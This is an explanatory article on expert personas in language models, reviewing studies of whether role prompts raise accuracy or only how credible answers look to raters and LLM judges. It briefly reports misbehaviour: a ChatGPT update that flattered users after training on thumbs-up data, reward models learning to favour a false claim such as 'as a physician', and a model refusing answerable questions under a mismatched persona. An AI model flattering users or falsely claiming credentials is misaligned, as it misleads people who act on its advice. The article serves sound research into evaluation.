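# Expert personas in language models and the credibility of their answers

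## What an expert persona is and what raters judge

Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and Claude, often answer as if they were specialists, such as a doctor, a tax lawyer or a world-class physicist. This assumed identity is called an expert persona, and a model may take it on whether or not a person has asked for it. People act on these answers, and people and other programs score them, so it matters whether the persona improves the answers or only makes them look better.

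### One wrong answer in four versions

How to stop a nosebleed, for example, is a simple question with a well-established answer. *Nosebleed*, an advice page from Britain's National Health Service (NHS), recommends sitting down, leaning forward, and pinching the nose just above the nostrils for 10 to 15 minutes. A common wrong answer is to tilt the head back. *Nosebleeds*, from the first-aid charity St John Ambulance, warns against this because blood can run down the throat and block the airway.

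Here is the wrong answer, written four ways.

| Version | What the rater reads |
|---|---|
| Plain | Sit down, tilt your head back and wait until the bleeding stops. |
| Expert style | Management of epistaxis: (1) seat the patient upright; (2) extend the neck; (3) hold this position until haemostasis. |
| Claimed expertise | As a physician, I advise you to sit down, tilt your head back and wait until the bleeding stops. |
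| Plain, with a source label | [Answer written by a physician] Sit down, tilt your head back and wait until the bleeding stops. |

All four contain the same mistake, and following any of them leaves blood in the throat. They differ only in what they suggest about the author.

Expert style means technical vocabulary, structure and depth that suggest a specialist, without an explicit claim to be one. Replacing "nosebleed" with "epistaxis" and "the end of the bleeding" with "haemostasis" adds no information. In real answers, however, expert style usually comes with extra content, such as a mechanism or a list of warnings, which can itself be right or wrong.

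Claimed expertise is a statement in the answer that its author has training, a licence or experience. A language model has no medical licence, so "as a physician" is false when a model writes it about itself, even if the advice is good.

A source label is a statement about who wrote the answer, added by someone other than the author, such as a website or an experimenter. The label may be true or false, and it may raise trust or lower it, as "AI-generated" might.

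A role prompt differs from all of these because it is an instruction to the model, and the rater often never sees it. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, used instructions as short as "You are an experienced cardiologist" and also wrote 38 specialist prompts to encourage professional terminology and a specialist's framing. *Principled Personas* (2025) counts a persona as expert only if it states an expertise, so "expert in math" qualifies but "a person with college-level education" does not.

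It is hard to predict from a role prompt alone how a model will write. A model told that it is an emergency physician and asked about the nosebleed may write "epistaxis" and number its steps without mentioning a career. It may write "as a physician" and then use everyday language. It may do both, or it may answer as plainly as it would have without the prompt. A model can also write "as a physician" with no role prompt. Anyone who wants to know what raters responded to therefore has to read the answers.

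An example from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, shows how easily these things are confused. Its earlier guidance recommended role prompts and included pairs of sample answers, one with a role and one without. In one pair, the model reviews a software licence agreement. Without a role, it lists three clauses and concludes that the agreement seems standard. When cast as general counsel of a large company, it marks each clause as a critical issue and ends by advising against signing, under the words "Professional Opinion".

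The role may have made the model a better lawyer, but the second prompt also mentioned that the software was for core data infrastructure and asked for a professional opinion, so the role was not the only change. The two answers also differ on a matter of fact. In the first, the customer keeps ownership of its modifications, while in the second, the vendor gains joint ownership. Anthropic printed a placeholder where the contract should be, so readers can't check which answer is right and can judge only which one sounds more like a lawyer.

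### Who rates answers, and what happens to the ratings

A rater is whoever scores or compares answers. Raters differ a good deal in what they are able to check.

Data companies pay crowd workers to compare answers under written instructions. Typically the worker sees two answers to the same question and marks which is better, and by how much. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, puts the price of one such comparison at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten. Crowd workers may not be able to judge specialist material, so *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (2025) takes its correct labels from qualified experts.

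Users also rate answers, by choosing between two responses in a chat window or by pressing a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. *Users as Annotators* (2025) describes them as knowing the subject well but paying uneven attention, so a casual user may pick either answer with equal probability. The point about knowledge holds for a programmer who asks about code, but it seems weaker for the nosebleed question, which people mostly ask because they don't know the answer.

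An LLM judge is a language model prompted to score or compare answers. It is far cheaper than a human rater, at under a cent per judgement by Lambert's estimate, and it often gets much the same instructions. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project to build reward models, gave its LLM judges the human annotators' guidelines almost unchanged. For judges that could not browse the web and had to rely on what they had learned in training, the developers removed the passages about web search.

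A reward model is also a program, but it only predicts what other raters would prefer. Developers train it on those raters' ratings and then use its scores to train another model. It has no separate standard of truth, so if the raters liked answers that open with "as a physician", it can learn to give such answers higher scores.

The usual way to train on ratings is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which Lambert describes in three steps. Developers first train a language model to answer questions. They then collect raters' preferences between answers and train a reward model on them. Finally, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Developers can also add other reward signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes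 a ChatGPT update of April 2025 that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward signal. The updated model flattered people so much that OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. OpenAI suspected that several changes had together caused the problem, and thought the user feedback had probably made it worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

Lambert adds that the answer a rater chooses is often not correct, only better than the alternatives. Suppose a rater compares the plain nosebleed answer with the one that begins "As a physician". Both are wrong, so the model cannot learn from either choice to lean the patient forward. But if raters choose the physician's version more often than not, the model can learn to use that opening phrase. Where a program can verify the result, as in much of mathematics, developers can reward correctness directly and the opening phrase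 earns no reward, but open-ended advice mostly still needs somebody's judgement.

### Accuracy, credibility and the signs of an expert

Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct by a standard independent of the rater. In the nosebleed example, that standard is the first-aid advice. Perceived credibility is how believable a rater finds an answer or its source. If an experimenter asks raters how accurate an answer is and records their average score as accuracy, the experimenter has measured perceived credibility, and the data cannot show any difference between the two.

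In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) distinguishes real experts from reputational ones. A real expert has a large stock of true beliefs in a field and the skill to apply them to new questions. A reputational expert is someone whom people widely believe to be an expert, whether or not that belief is true. Goldman traces the problem of telling them apart to Plato's *Charmides*, in which Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a true doctor from someone pretending to be one.

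A rater who knows first aid can mark all four nosebleed answers wrong without considering who is speaking. *Third-hand evaluation of science-related information* (2025) explains that researchers in science education call judging the claim itself first-hand evaluation and judging its source second-hand evaluation. A rater who cannot judge the claim can only judge the source, and this is the judgment a persona can affect.

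It can be reasonable to judge an answer by its source. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argued that a layperson can be fully rational in deferring to an expert whose reasons they don't understand, as long as they have good grounds to think the expert has done the necessary inquiry. Nobody has time to investigate everything they believe, and on Hardwig's account, people who insisted on thinking for themselves about every subject would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs than people who deferred. Hardwig also recognized that laypeople cannot defer rationally if they have no way of finding out who the experts are.

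Much therefore depends on how people recognise experts. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a novice might use: the arguments the experts give, agreement from other experts, appraisals by other experts (including credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. A medical degree is some evidence of expertise because other doctors examined the candidate before granting it. A human doctor who truthfully says "as a physician" has passed those examinations.

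A model can claim expertise in a few words, but no examiner has certified the claim, and making it adds nothing to what the model knows. Even in people, an expert style is weak evidence of expertise. Goldman warns that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are, and cites Scott Brewer's remark that demeanour is an especially poor guide where there is a lucrative market for it. Training on ratings looks like such a market, since it rewards any manner that raters prefer.

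The signs may still have some value in a model's case. Specialist vocabulary may well go together with correct statements in the text models learn from, and a role prompt might draw out knowledge that a plain prompt leaves unused. If so, the persona's credibility would be partly justified. A model can also have a track record in Goldman's sense, because anyone can ask it a thousand questions and count the correct answers.

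### Three questions to test

Anthropic's earlier guidance listed "enhanced accuracy" first among the reasons to assign a role. The current guide, *Prompting best practices*, recommends a role because it focuses the model's "behavior and tone", and its passage on roles no longer mentions accuracy. This change in wording isn't evidence of whether a persona makes answers more accurate. Testing that requires giving the same model the same questions with and without the persona and marking the answers against a key.

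To test whether the persona makes answers more believable, researchers have to keep the content fixed while changing the signs of expertise, as in the four nosebleed answers. Otherwise a higher score might reflect better advice.

The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that a rater accepts as correct. It is used to test whether an expert persona leads raters to accept more wrong answers.

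A gain in believability doesn't show how much more often raters accept wrong answers, because the gain could fall mostly on right answers. Suppose a rater sees 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones and accepts 100 in all, but accepts 120 when the answers come with a persona. Here are three ways that could happen, using invented numbers.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Total accepted |
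|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Persona, gain on right answers only | 90 | 30 | 120 |
| Persona, gain on both | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Persona, gain on wrong answers only | 70 | 50 | 120 |

An experimenter who recorded only the totals would find the same increase in every case. But the false acceptance rate stays at 30% if the additional accepted answers are right, and rises to 50% if they are wrong. To tell these cases apart, the experimenter has to measure a rater's discrimination (how well the rater tells right answers from wrong) separately from the rater's leniency (how readily the rater accepts any answer).

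A persona can make a wrong answer more believable without misleading anyone. If a rater acts only on answers that score 4 or more out of 5, raising a wrong answer from 2 to 3 doesn't change what the rater does. A smaller rise, from 3.9 to 4.1, would do more harm because the rater would then act on the answer.

The number of wrong answers a rater accepts also depends on how accurate the answers are. Suppose the persona raises the false acceptance rate from 30% to 40% but cuts the wrong answers from 100 in 200 to 60 in 200. The rater then accepts 24 wrong answers instead of 30, even though each wrong answer is more likely to be accepted.

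## Testing whether a role prompt makes answers more accurate

The idea that a model answers better when told to be an expert spread quickly after ChatGPT came out. By June 2023, a popular Reddit guide was recommending "Act as a {role}", according to *Principled Personas*. Early research seemed to support the idea. *ExpertPrompting* (Xu and colleagues, 2023) gave a model a detailed description of an expert suited to each question, and according to *Scientific Agents* (Kassis, 2026), this improved the answers. But a language model judged those answers, and its higher ratings do not necessarily mean they were more accurate.

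The companies that make the models gave the same advice. Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) collected examples in *Playing Pretend*. Google tells users to "assign a role" in its Vertex AI guide, Anthropic has offered "You are an expert AI tax analyst" in its documentation, and OpenAI suggests "You are a world-class Python developer" in its developer materials. The advice assumes that a persona steers the model towards approaches that tend to give correct answers.

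Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2024), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, tested 162 roles on 2,410 factual questions with four families of models. Adding a persona did not improve accuracy over having none. Accuracy rose significantly when they picked the best persona for each question after seeing the results, but methods for picking it in advance often did no better than choosing at random.

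That after-the-fact gain is less impressive than it sounds. If ten personas each have an independent 30% chance of getting a question right, at least one of them will be right 97% of the time, even though none is better than the rest.

### What a fair test needs

Most tests use multiple-choice questions, so that a program can mark the answers, and put them to the same model under several prompts.

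| Condition | Example for a physics question | What it helps rule out |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | The question alone | The model would have done just as well without the role prompt |
| Matching expert | "You are an expert in physics" | (This is the prompt under test) |
| Mismatched expert | "You are an expert in law" | Any mention of expertise works, whatever the field |
| Irrelevant detail | "Your favorite color is green" | Any extra sentence shifts accuracy as much |
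| Low-knowledge persona | "You are a layperson with no special training" | The test is too blunt to pick up any effect |
| Long text tied to no particular field | A general guide to careful scientific work | Length or general advice explains the result |

*Principled Personas* reviewed 21 papers that used personas to improve performance and found that several didn't test the model without a persona. One was a 2023 study by Salewski and colleagues, in which personas with expertise in the right field outperformed those with expertise in the wrong one. Without a no-persona baseline, this could mean that the right expert persona helps or that the wrong one hurts.

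The experimenter also has to decide how to score calls that return no answer. Kassis tested long descriptions of professions on Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. On one set of questions, 27.9% of the calls with a short baseline prompt failed at the first attempt because of provider errors, compared with 1.2% of the calls with a matching profession. If those failures count as wrong answers, the matching profession leads by 17.6 percentage points. A description of an unrelated profession and a general guide for scientists in any field did just as well, so the lead did not come from expertise in the subject. When Kassis retried the failed calls, the lead shrank to 0.8 points.

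Repeated sampling matters because models choose their words partly at random. When Kassis put 280 questions to the model three times with an identical baseline prompt, the mark changed at least once on 11% of them. A single run with a persona and a single run without one will disagree on many questions even if the persona does nothing. Asking each question many times averages out this random variation, but it can't replace having more questions, since 25 answers to each of 198 questions still cover only 198.

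Finally, the analysis should be paired, comparing the two prompts question by question. On 1,193 questions from SuperGPQA, a graduate-level test, Kassis's baseline prompt and the prompt naming the matching profession were both right or both wrong on 1,116. The profession prompt alone was right on 43, and the baseline alone on 34. If naming the profession made no difference, each of those 77 questions would be equally likely to favor either prompt, and a split at least as uneven as 43 to 34 would occur more than a third of the time. This is the reasoning behind McNemar's test, a standard test for paired right-or-wrong data. Treating the two scores as if they came from different questions would make the margin of error on the nine-question difference about two and a half times as wide.

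### The Wharton study

Basil and colleagues, working with the Wharton School's Generative AI Labs, published a test with most of these controls in December 2025. They used six models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The models answered two sets of hard questions. The first, GPQA Diamond, has 198 PhD-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People with PhDs in the relevant field get 65% right, and skilled non-experts get 34% even with unrestricted use of the web. The second set has 300 questions from the engineering, law and chemistry sections of MMLU-Pro, which offers ten options per question, so random guessing would get about 10% right. Every model answered every question 25 times under each prompt, so each model gave 4,950 answers per prompt on GPQA Diamond and 7,500 on MMLU-Pro.

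The test used twelve prompts. One was the baseline, eight described a "world-class expert" in a field, from physics to history, and three described someone who knows little: a layperson, a young child who sometimes mixes things up, and a four-year-old who thinks the moon is made of cheese.

On GPQA Diamond, no expert persona reliably improved the accuracy of any of the six models. The only significant gain came from the young child persona, which raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy by 9.8 points (95% interval 2.9 to 16.4). Basil and colleagues attribute this to a quirk of the model. With dozens of comparisons, a few will also look significant by luck. The same gain from a "physics expert" persona could be luck too, but it would have been much easier to believe.

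On MMLU-Pro, five of the six models gained nothing significant from any expert persona, and nine comparisons were significantly worse than the baseline. Gemini 2.0 Flash was the exception, improving under five expert personas. The engineering persona added 8.9 points (3.3 to 14.8), but each persona was tested on all 300 questions, including those about law and chemistry. Since five different personas helped on the same mixed set of questions, the gains probably came more from something the prompts share, such as the words "world-class expert", than from engineering knowledge. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no such gain.

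The low-knowledge personas often lowered accuracy. On GPQA Diamond, all three lowered o4-mini's accuracy, and the toddler persona also lowered GPT-4o's. Knowledge at Wharton, the school's online magazine, reports that the toddler persona reduced accuracy in four of the six models. So the models do respond to the role, and the test can detect it. One plausible explanation is that a model already aims for correct answers without a persona, so a role can keep it from using what it learned but can't supply missing facts.

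Basil and colleagues also compared experts by how well they fitted the question, such as a physics expert, a maths expert and an economics expert for a physics question. Matching the expert to the question brought no significant gain over the baseline on GPQA Diamond. With a mismatched expert, Gemini 2.5 Flash often refused to answer, on average in 10.56 of 25 trials per question, typically on the grounds that it lacked the relevant expertise.

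Refusals on that scale can badly distort a comparison. A model might get 60% of the questions right when it answers them all. If a mismatched expert persona makes it refuse 42% of them, regardless of whether it knows the answer, and refusals count as wrong, its score drops to about 35%. A matching persona that answers every question would then score 25 points higher without adding any knowledge. An accuracy test should therefore report refusals separately, and a study like Salewski's needs its baseline.

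The Wharton result does not prove that expert personas have no effect on accuracy, for two reasons. First, the researchers' baseline used GPQA's default system prompt (a standing instruction that comes before the question), which reads "You are a very intelligent assistant, who follows instructions directly." The study therefore measured what "world-class expert" adds when the model has already been told it is intelligent. Second, the published intervals extend roughly six points either way, so the study could easily have missed a real gain of two or three points.

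### Names, favourite colours and nine open models

*Principled Personas* came out a few months before the Wharton report and is somewhat more favorable to role prompts. It covers nine open-weight models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, which answered 21,575 questions in 27 tasks on factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. The researchers set the models to always pick the most likely next word, so they took one answer per question instead of 25.

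The study tested two kinds of expert. A fixed expert, such as "expert in biology", stayed the same for a whole task. For a tailored expert, another language model read each question and named a suitable speciality at one of three levels of detail. For a maths problem, these might be mathematics, real analysis, and the properties of the ceiling function.

Expert personas helped or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of expert. Llama-3.1-70B had the best results, as tailored experts never significantly harmed its performance and those with the middle level of detail improved it in 37% of tasks. The most specialised experts made Gemma-2-27B worse in 22% of tasks and better in 11%. Across all models and tasks combined, tailored experts improved performance significantly, while fixed experts had a positive effect that was not statistically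 significant.

The tailored expert personas also give the model a hint about the problem. For example, telling a model that it is an expert in the properties of the ceiling function also tells it which concept is key to the problem. A prompt that named the topic without claiming expertise would show how much of the gain comes from this hint, but the study's list of personas doesn't include one.

More surprisingly, irrelevant details changed the models' accuracy. The researchers told the models, for example, that their name was Gustavo or Yumi, or that their favourite colour was green. This significantly changed accuracy in 14% to 59% of tasks, depending on the model and the detail, mostly for the worse. The largest drop was almost 30 points. Llama-3.1-70B was among the most affected models despite its size.

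For each model and task, the study takes the worst result among twelve names or six colours, and the 30-point drop is the largest of these. The typical effect was much smaller, although the pooled analysis still found a significant drop. It is unclear how a favourite colour could make a model lose that much knowledge. The colour may instead have changed the layout of the answers. The marking program searched for expected patterns of text, so a correct answer in an unexpected format could score zero.

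The researchers tried telling the models that irrelevant traits should not affect the quality of their answers. They also had each model answer without a persona first and then revise its answer in character. These measures made models with at least 70 billion parameters steadier, but overall they weakened the benefit of expert personas and did not make the models more robust.

### Why the two studies sound different

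Much of the disagreement is about what counts as success. *Principled Personas* holds that a good model should be competent without being told to be an expert, so it requires only that the expert persona do no harm. It therefore counts a non-significant result, such as a score of 60% with and without the persona, as a success. Basil and colleagues asked whether the persona improves accuracy, so they count the same result as a failure.

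The choice of subjects matters too. In *Principled Personas*, expertise tended to help or make no difference on history questions, but to harm or make no difference in physics and engineering. The Wharton study used GPQA Diamond, which includes physics, and three MMLU-Pro subjects, one of which was engineering, so it may have tested role prompts where they work least well. But *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) also found lower scores on MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro, which covers a broader range of material.

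The models also differ. Three of the six in the Wharton study, o3-mini, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are reasoning models, which can work through a problem at length before answering. If a role prompt helps older models partly by prompting more careful answers, a reasoning model might gain little from one. Lennart Meincke, who co-wrote the Wharton study, told Knowledge at Wharton that when language models first came out, people assumed personas would help, "but it matters less today". That may be right, though Zheng and colleagues found no average gain in older models either.

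A weak baseline can make a role prompt look very effective. Khan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, tested 20 older models on seven benchmarks with prompts that combined an expert role with an instruction to think step by step. The largest gain was 44 points, when Gemma3-12b went from 23% to 67% on AQuA-RAT, a set of algebra problems with five options each. Random guessing would score about 20% on this benchmark, so the baseline was barely above chance.

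But 23% on AQuA-RAT is barely better than guessing, and the same model scored 85% without a role on GSM8K, another set of maths word problems. It seems unlikely that the model could do so well on one and so badly on the other. The marking program may have failed to find many of its AQuA-RAT answers until the new prompt changed how it wrote them. On a third benchmark, of commonsense questions, the model's score fell from 85% without a role to 51% with one.

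Khan and colleagues also report only the best combination of role and placement for each model and benchmark. They count this combination as beating the better of two baselines in about two-thirds of cases. For most of the open models, they tried two roles from a fixed list in three positions, so they compared six role prompts with two baselines. If all eight prompts differed only by chance, one of the six role prompts would score highest 75% of the time, so winning two-thirds of the time is no evidence that the roles help.

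Some of their results for unlikely experts support the same conclusion. GPT-4o-mini scored 79% on the algebra problems with its best expert role and slightly higher as a politician. As a poet it scored 20%, the score expected from random guessing.

### Tests on newer models

The models in the Wharton study and in *Principled Personas* are several generations old. A few studies from 2026 test newer models, but only Kassis's comes close to a full test with an answer key on a recent model.

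Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, tested eight reasoning models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, on the American law school admission test. In one prompt, Ku simply asked for the answer. In another, Ku cast the model as an instructor with a perfect score and told it to work through the premises and eliminate wrong options. GPT-5 answered 98.8% of 1,037 questions correctly with the first prompt and 98.6% with the second.

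Unlike most researchers, Ku ran an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out any difference larger than a chosen margin, in this case two points. A non-significant difference alone may only mean that a study was too small. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, the data ruled out a larger difference in every comparison. However, GPT-5 was already so close to 100% that it could not have gained more than 1.2 points. The two smallest models had plenty of room to improve, but one rose by 1.2 points and the other fell by 1.5, and neither showed a significant difference between prompts. The persona came with a method for solving the questions, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the persona from that of the method.

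Kassis's study has better controls. In September 2026, Kassis gave Gemini 3.8 Flash 4,488 questions from nine science tasks under five prompts:

- "You are a helpful assistant", as the baseline
- a one-sentence role, such as "You are an experienced bioinformatician"
- a full profile of the matching profession, typically about 2,500 words on its methods, tools and common mistakes
- a profile of an unrelated profession, of similar length
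- a general guide to scientific rigour

A program marked every answer.

The one-sentence role is the closest to what most people would type. It did better than the baseline on four tasks and worse on five, and its average accuracy across the nine was about 0.2 points lower. The full profiles averaged 0.6 points below the baseline, with a 95% interval from 1.5 below to 0.2 above, and scored slightly lower than the profiles of unrelated professions. Using the full profiles also made each successful call 2.2 to 4.5 times as expensive.

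In a separate experiment, the model used software tools to solve 60 bioinformatics problems, with three attempts at each. It solved 57% of them with the baseline prompt and 47% with the full profile. Much of that gap came from limits on time and text, because the long profile was resent at every step and used up the allowance. Among first-round attempts that finished, about 88% succeeded with either prompt.

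Kassis works for K-Dense, the company that made the profiles, and so had reason to hope for a better result. That makes the finding more convincing than a similar one from a sceptic. But Kassis was the only author and tested only one model, so extending the finding to larger models would be a guess.

In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) included more recent models, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They took real requests in which users had assigned a role and compared the answers with and without it. An LLM judge scored correctness without an answer key, so the study does not test accuracy in the sense used here. When they re-scored 200 pairs with judges from other model families, whether the role raised or lowered correctness scores depended on the judge.

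They did use a program to check whether answers obeyed explicit instructions about things such as length, format and required words. With the persona, the share of answers that obeyed all of their instructions fell by 17 to 30 percentage points in all eight models. In one of their examples, the user asks for exactly eight sentences and a fixed closing phrase, and a model told to be a data scientist is less likely to follow requests like that.

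## Comparing rated quality with accuracy under an expert persona

In most of the accuracy tests, an expert persona made little difference or slightly lowered scores. Raters may still prefer answers written under the persona, as the LLM judge did in *ExpertPrompting*. To find out whether ratings and accuracy diverge, researchers have to measure both, preferably on the same answers.

### Scoring the same answers twice

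The experiment needs questions that have an answer key but call for a written answer, such as how to stop a nosebleed. The model answers each question with and without the expert persona. A marker uses the key to judge each answer right or wrong, and a rater without the key scores its quality. Neither knows which prompt produced the answer. The persona can sway the marker too, so it helps to reduce each answer to its claim ("tilt the head back") before marking it.

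Accuracy and rated quality are measured in different units, so a change of four percentage points can't be compared directly with a change of half a point on a ten-point scale. But the answers written without a persona show how much higher the rater scores right answers than wrong ones. Suppose 70% of them are right, and the rater gives right answers 8 out of 10 on average and wrong ones 5. The overall average is then 7.1. If the persona cuts accuracy to 60% and the rater scores right and wrong answers as before, the average should drop to 6.8. If it rises to 7.4 instead, the persona's answers are scoring 0.6 points higher than expected from their accuracy.

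Those 0.6 points aren't necessarily a mistake, because a rater who scores overall quality may be rewarding a clearer layout or a useful warning. They are harder to justify if the rater was supposed to score only accuracy.

Three studies from 2026 set ratings beside some measure of accuracy, and each leaves out part of this design.

### Multiple-choice accuracy and judged writing

*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* measures accuracy on MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, and rated quality on MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended requests in eight categories. An LLM judge, Qwen3-32B, scored the MT-Bench answers from 1 to 10. The researchers wrote each persona in three lengths, from "You are a STEM expert" to a paragraph of about 150 tokens (words or pieces of words).

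On MMLU, accuracy fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with the shortest persona and 66.3% with the longest. On MT-Bench, long personas raised the judge's scores in writing, roleplay, reasoning (+0.40), extracting information from a text (+0.65) and STEM (+0.60). They lowered scores in coding (−0.65), humanities (−0.20) and maths (−0.10).

In one of the paper's examples, an email requesting feedback on a financial report scored 7 without a persona and 9 with a writer persona, which added a subject line and listed what the supervisor should comment on. The email contains hardly any facts to get wrong, so it may deserve the higher score. In another example, Mistral-7B was asked how likely two dice are to total at least 3. Without a persona, it correctly answered 35/36 and scored 9. With a mathematician persona, it added 3 and 6 to get nine outcomes, and scored 1.5. The judge caught the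 error, and the rating fell along with the accuracy.

The researchers attribute the pattern to when a model learns each skill. It learns facts, maths and coding mainly in pretraining, by learning to predict a huge body of text. Later training on instructions and ratings is the main source of its tone, format and ability to do as the user asks. The researchers suggest that a persona switches the model into an "instruction-following mode" that makes it worse at recall, but they call this only a possible explanation.

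They tested this explanation indirectly. Longer personas lowered MMLU accuracy more, and models trained more heavily to follow system prompts lost more accuracy, which both fit the explanation. But any extra text might lower accuracy, and unlike Kassis, they did not test a text of equal length without a persona. Unsuitable personas also lowered accuracy about as much as suitable ones. Averaged over all twelve personas, MMLU accuracy was 66.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and 49.1% for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 69.0% and 46.3% for the matching expert.

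The researchers seem to have sorted the tasks after seeing the results. They group STEM, where scores rose, with formatting skills, and the humanities, where scores fell, with recall, even though science and humanities questions both call for facts.

The headline figures appear to come from one model, Qwen2.5-7B. The paper's full results for five models, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters, show a less clear pattern.

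| Model | Judge's score, no persona | Judge's score, matching expert | MMLU, no persona | MMLU, matching expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.56 | 7.53 | 71.7% | 69.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 8.74 | 7.16 | 59.8% | 58.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.23 | 7.46 | 68.4% | 46.3% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 6.51 | 6.73 | 53.1% | 50.5% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 6.78 | 6.73 | 52.6% | 34.4% |

Only the two Llama models combine higher ratings with lower accuracy. With Mistral-7B both fell, and the ratings fell a long way.

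Part of Llama-3.1-8B's 22-point drop looks like a fault in the test rather than a loss of knowledge. On social science questions the model scored 21.8%, below the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers had no social science expert among their personas, so they used a description of a "genuinely helpful assistant" instead. With the same description, the model scored 68.0% on MMLU's miscellaneous questions. The scoring method may explain the low social science score. Instead of having the model write an answer, a program picked the letter from A to D with the highest probability. A prompt that makes the model favor one letter can therefore ruin the score without affecting the model's knowledge.

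Qwen2.5-7B's results are similarly odd. The text reports that its scores fell in all four subject groups with the matching expert, but in the full table its STEM and humanities scores are identical with and without the expert. The whole drop in the table comes from the other two groups, in which the "expert" was the helpful assistant.

Scores like these are fragile. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) reports that changes to the prompt and sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, can lead to entirely different conclusions about personas on multiple-choice tests. The MT-Bench results also rest on only ten questions per category. The margins of error on Qwen's two coding scores are 0.58 and 1.0, so a difference of 0.65 could easily be chance.

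The paper's most direct evidence that a rater was misled comes from a training method in which a model grades its own answers. Mistral-7B preferred its own mathematician-persona answers in 68 of 100 comparisons, but the outside judge scored that persona 2.95 points below the baseline on MT-Bench. The researchers conclude that Mistral was rewarding long, step-by-step formatting instead of correct maths. That is plausible, but the two graders judged answers to different questions. Mistral graded answers to questions it had made up, and the outside judge graded answers to ten other questions.

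The results suggest that an expert persona can raise a judge's ratings on some tasks and lower test scores on others. They don't show that a judge gave higher ratings to answers that had become less accurate, because nobody rated the MMLU answers or marked the MT-Bench answers against a key.

### More depth, less clarity

Xiao and colleagues took all their scores from one set of answers. GPT-4o mini answered 1,140 open questions in six fields, such as whether to worry about chest pain that gets worse on the stairs. It answered with no role, with a one-line expert role, and with one of the 38 specialist prompts. The most successful way of choosing a specialist was to have a search program shortlist the prompts closest to the question and another model pick one. Claude Haiku 4.5 then scored every answer from 1 to 5 on six qualities, without being shown which prompt had produced it.

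| Judged quality | No role | One-line role | Selected specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth of expertise | 3.64 | 3.82 | 3.92 |
| Clarity | 4.90 | 4.72 | 4.55 |
| Accuracy | 4.05 | 4.05 | 4.01 |
| Safety | 4.69 | 4.63 | 4.81 |
| Average of all six | 4.39 | 4.37 | 4.38 |

The average barely changes, mostly because the gain in depth and the loss of clarity cancel out. Judged by the average alone, role prompts would seem to do nothing. The one-line role produced about two-thirds of the extra depth with about half the loss of clarity.

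Whether the specialist prompt is worth the loss of clarity depends on the question. When people wanted advice, it scored slightly higher overall than no role (4.40 against 4.38). When they wanted an explanation, such as how higher interest rates bring down inflation, it scored lower (4.32 against 4.44). It also scored higher in medicine and psychology and lower in finance, law, science and technology. Xiao and colleagues think that people asking for advice benefit from caution and structured recommendations, while people asking for an explanation mostly want plain language. The loss of clarity also affects credibility, because a reader who can't follow an answer can judge it only by its source.

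The researchers wrote the specialist prompts to encourage professional terminology, so the depth score may have risen partly because the model used more of it and the judge counted it as depth. They acknowledge that the judge may have this preference.

The accuracy score requires even more care in interpretation because Xiao and colleagues had no answer key. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated how accurate the answers were, so its scores of 4.05 and 4.01 measure perceived credibility.

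Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 LLM judges, including the one used here, Claude Haiku 4.5, on 350 pairs of answers labelled for objective correctness. Haiku agreed with the label on 83% of them. Guessing would get about half right, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Haiku's kappa was 0.65, which is respectable, but it was still wrong on about one pair in six. Scoring a single answer with nothing to compare it with may well be harder. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) cites evidence that judges without a reference answer tend to score wrong answers too highly.

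The nearly flat accuracy score therefore has several possible explanations. The persona may not have affected accuracy, which would agree with the Wharton study's results for the same model on multiple-choice questions. Or accuracy may have fallen while the judge scored the specialist's answers too leniently. Accuracy could even have improved slightly, with the gain hidden because the judge marked down dense writing. Checking a few hundred of the answers against a key would help considerably in deciding between these explanations.

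### Length as a rival explanation

Xiao and colleagues report that answers written under the specialist prompts were substantially longer, but they do not give the lengths and did not adjust the scores for length. The extra depth might therefore be a result of the answers being longer.

Language models differ as judges in how they respond to the length of an answer. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested this with 50 pairs of answers. In each pair, one answer was a padded version of the other, nearly three times as long, so a fair judge should call a tie. The bias score was the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the longer answer minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one. Llama 3.3-70B scored +0.44 and Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40, while GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter answer (−0.12).

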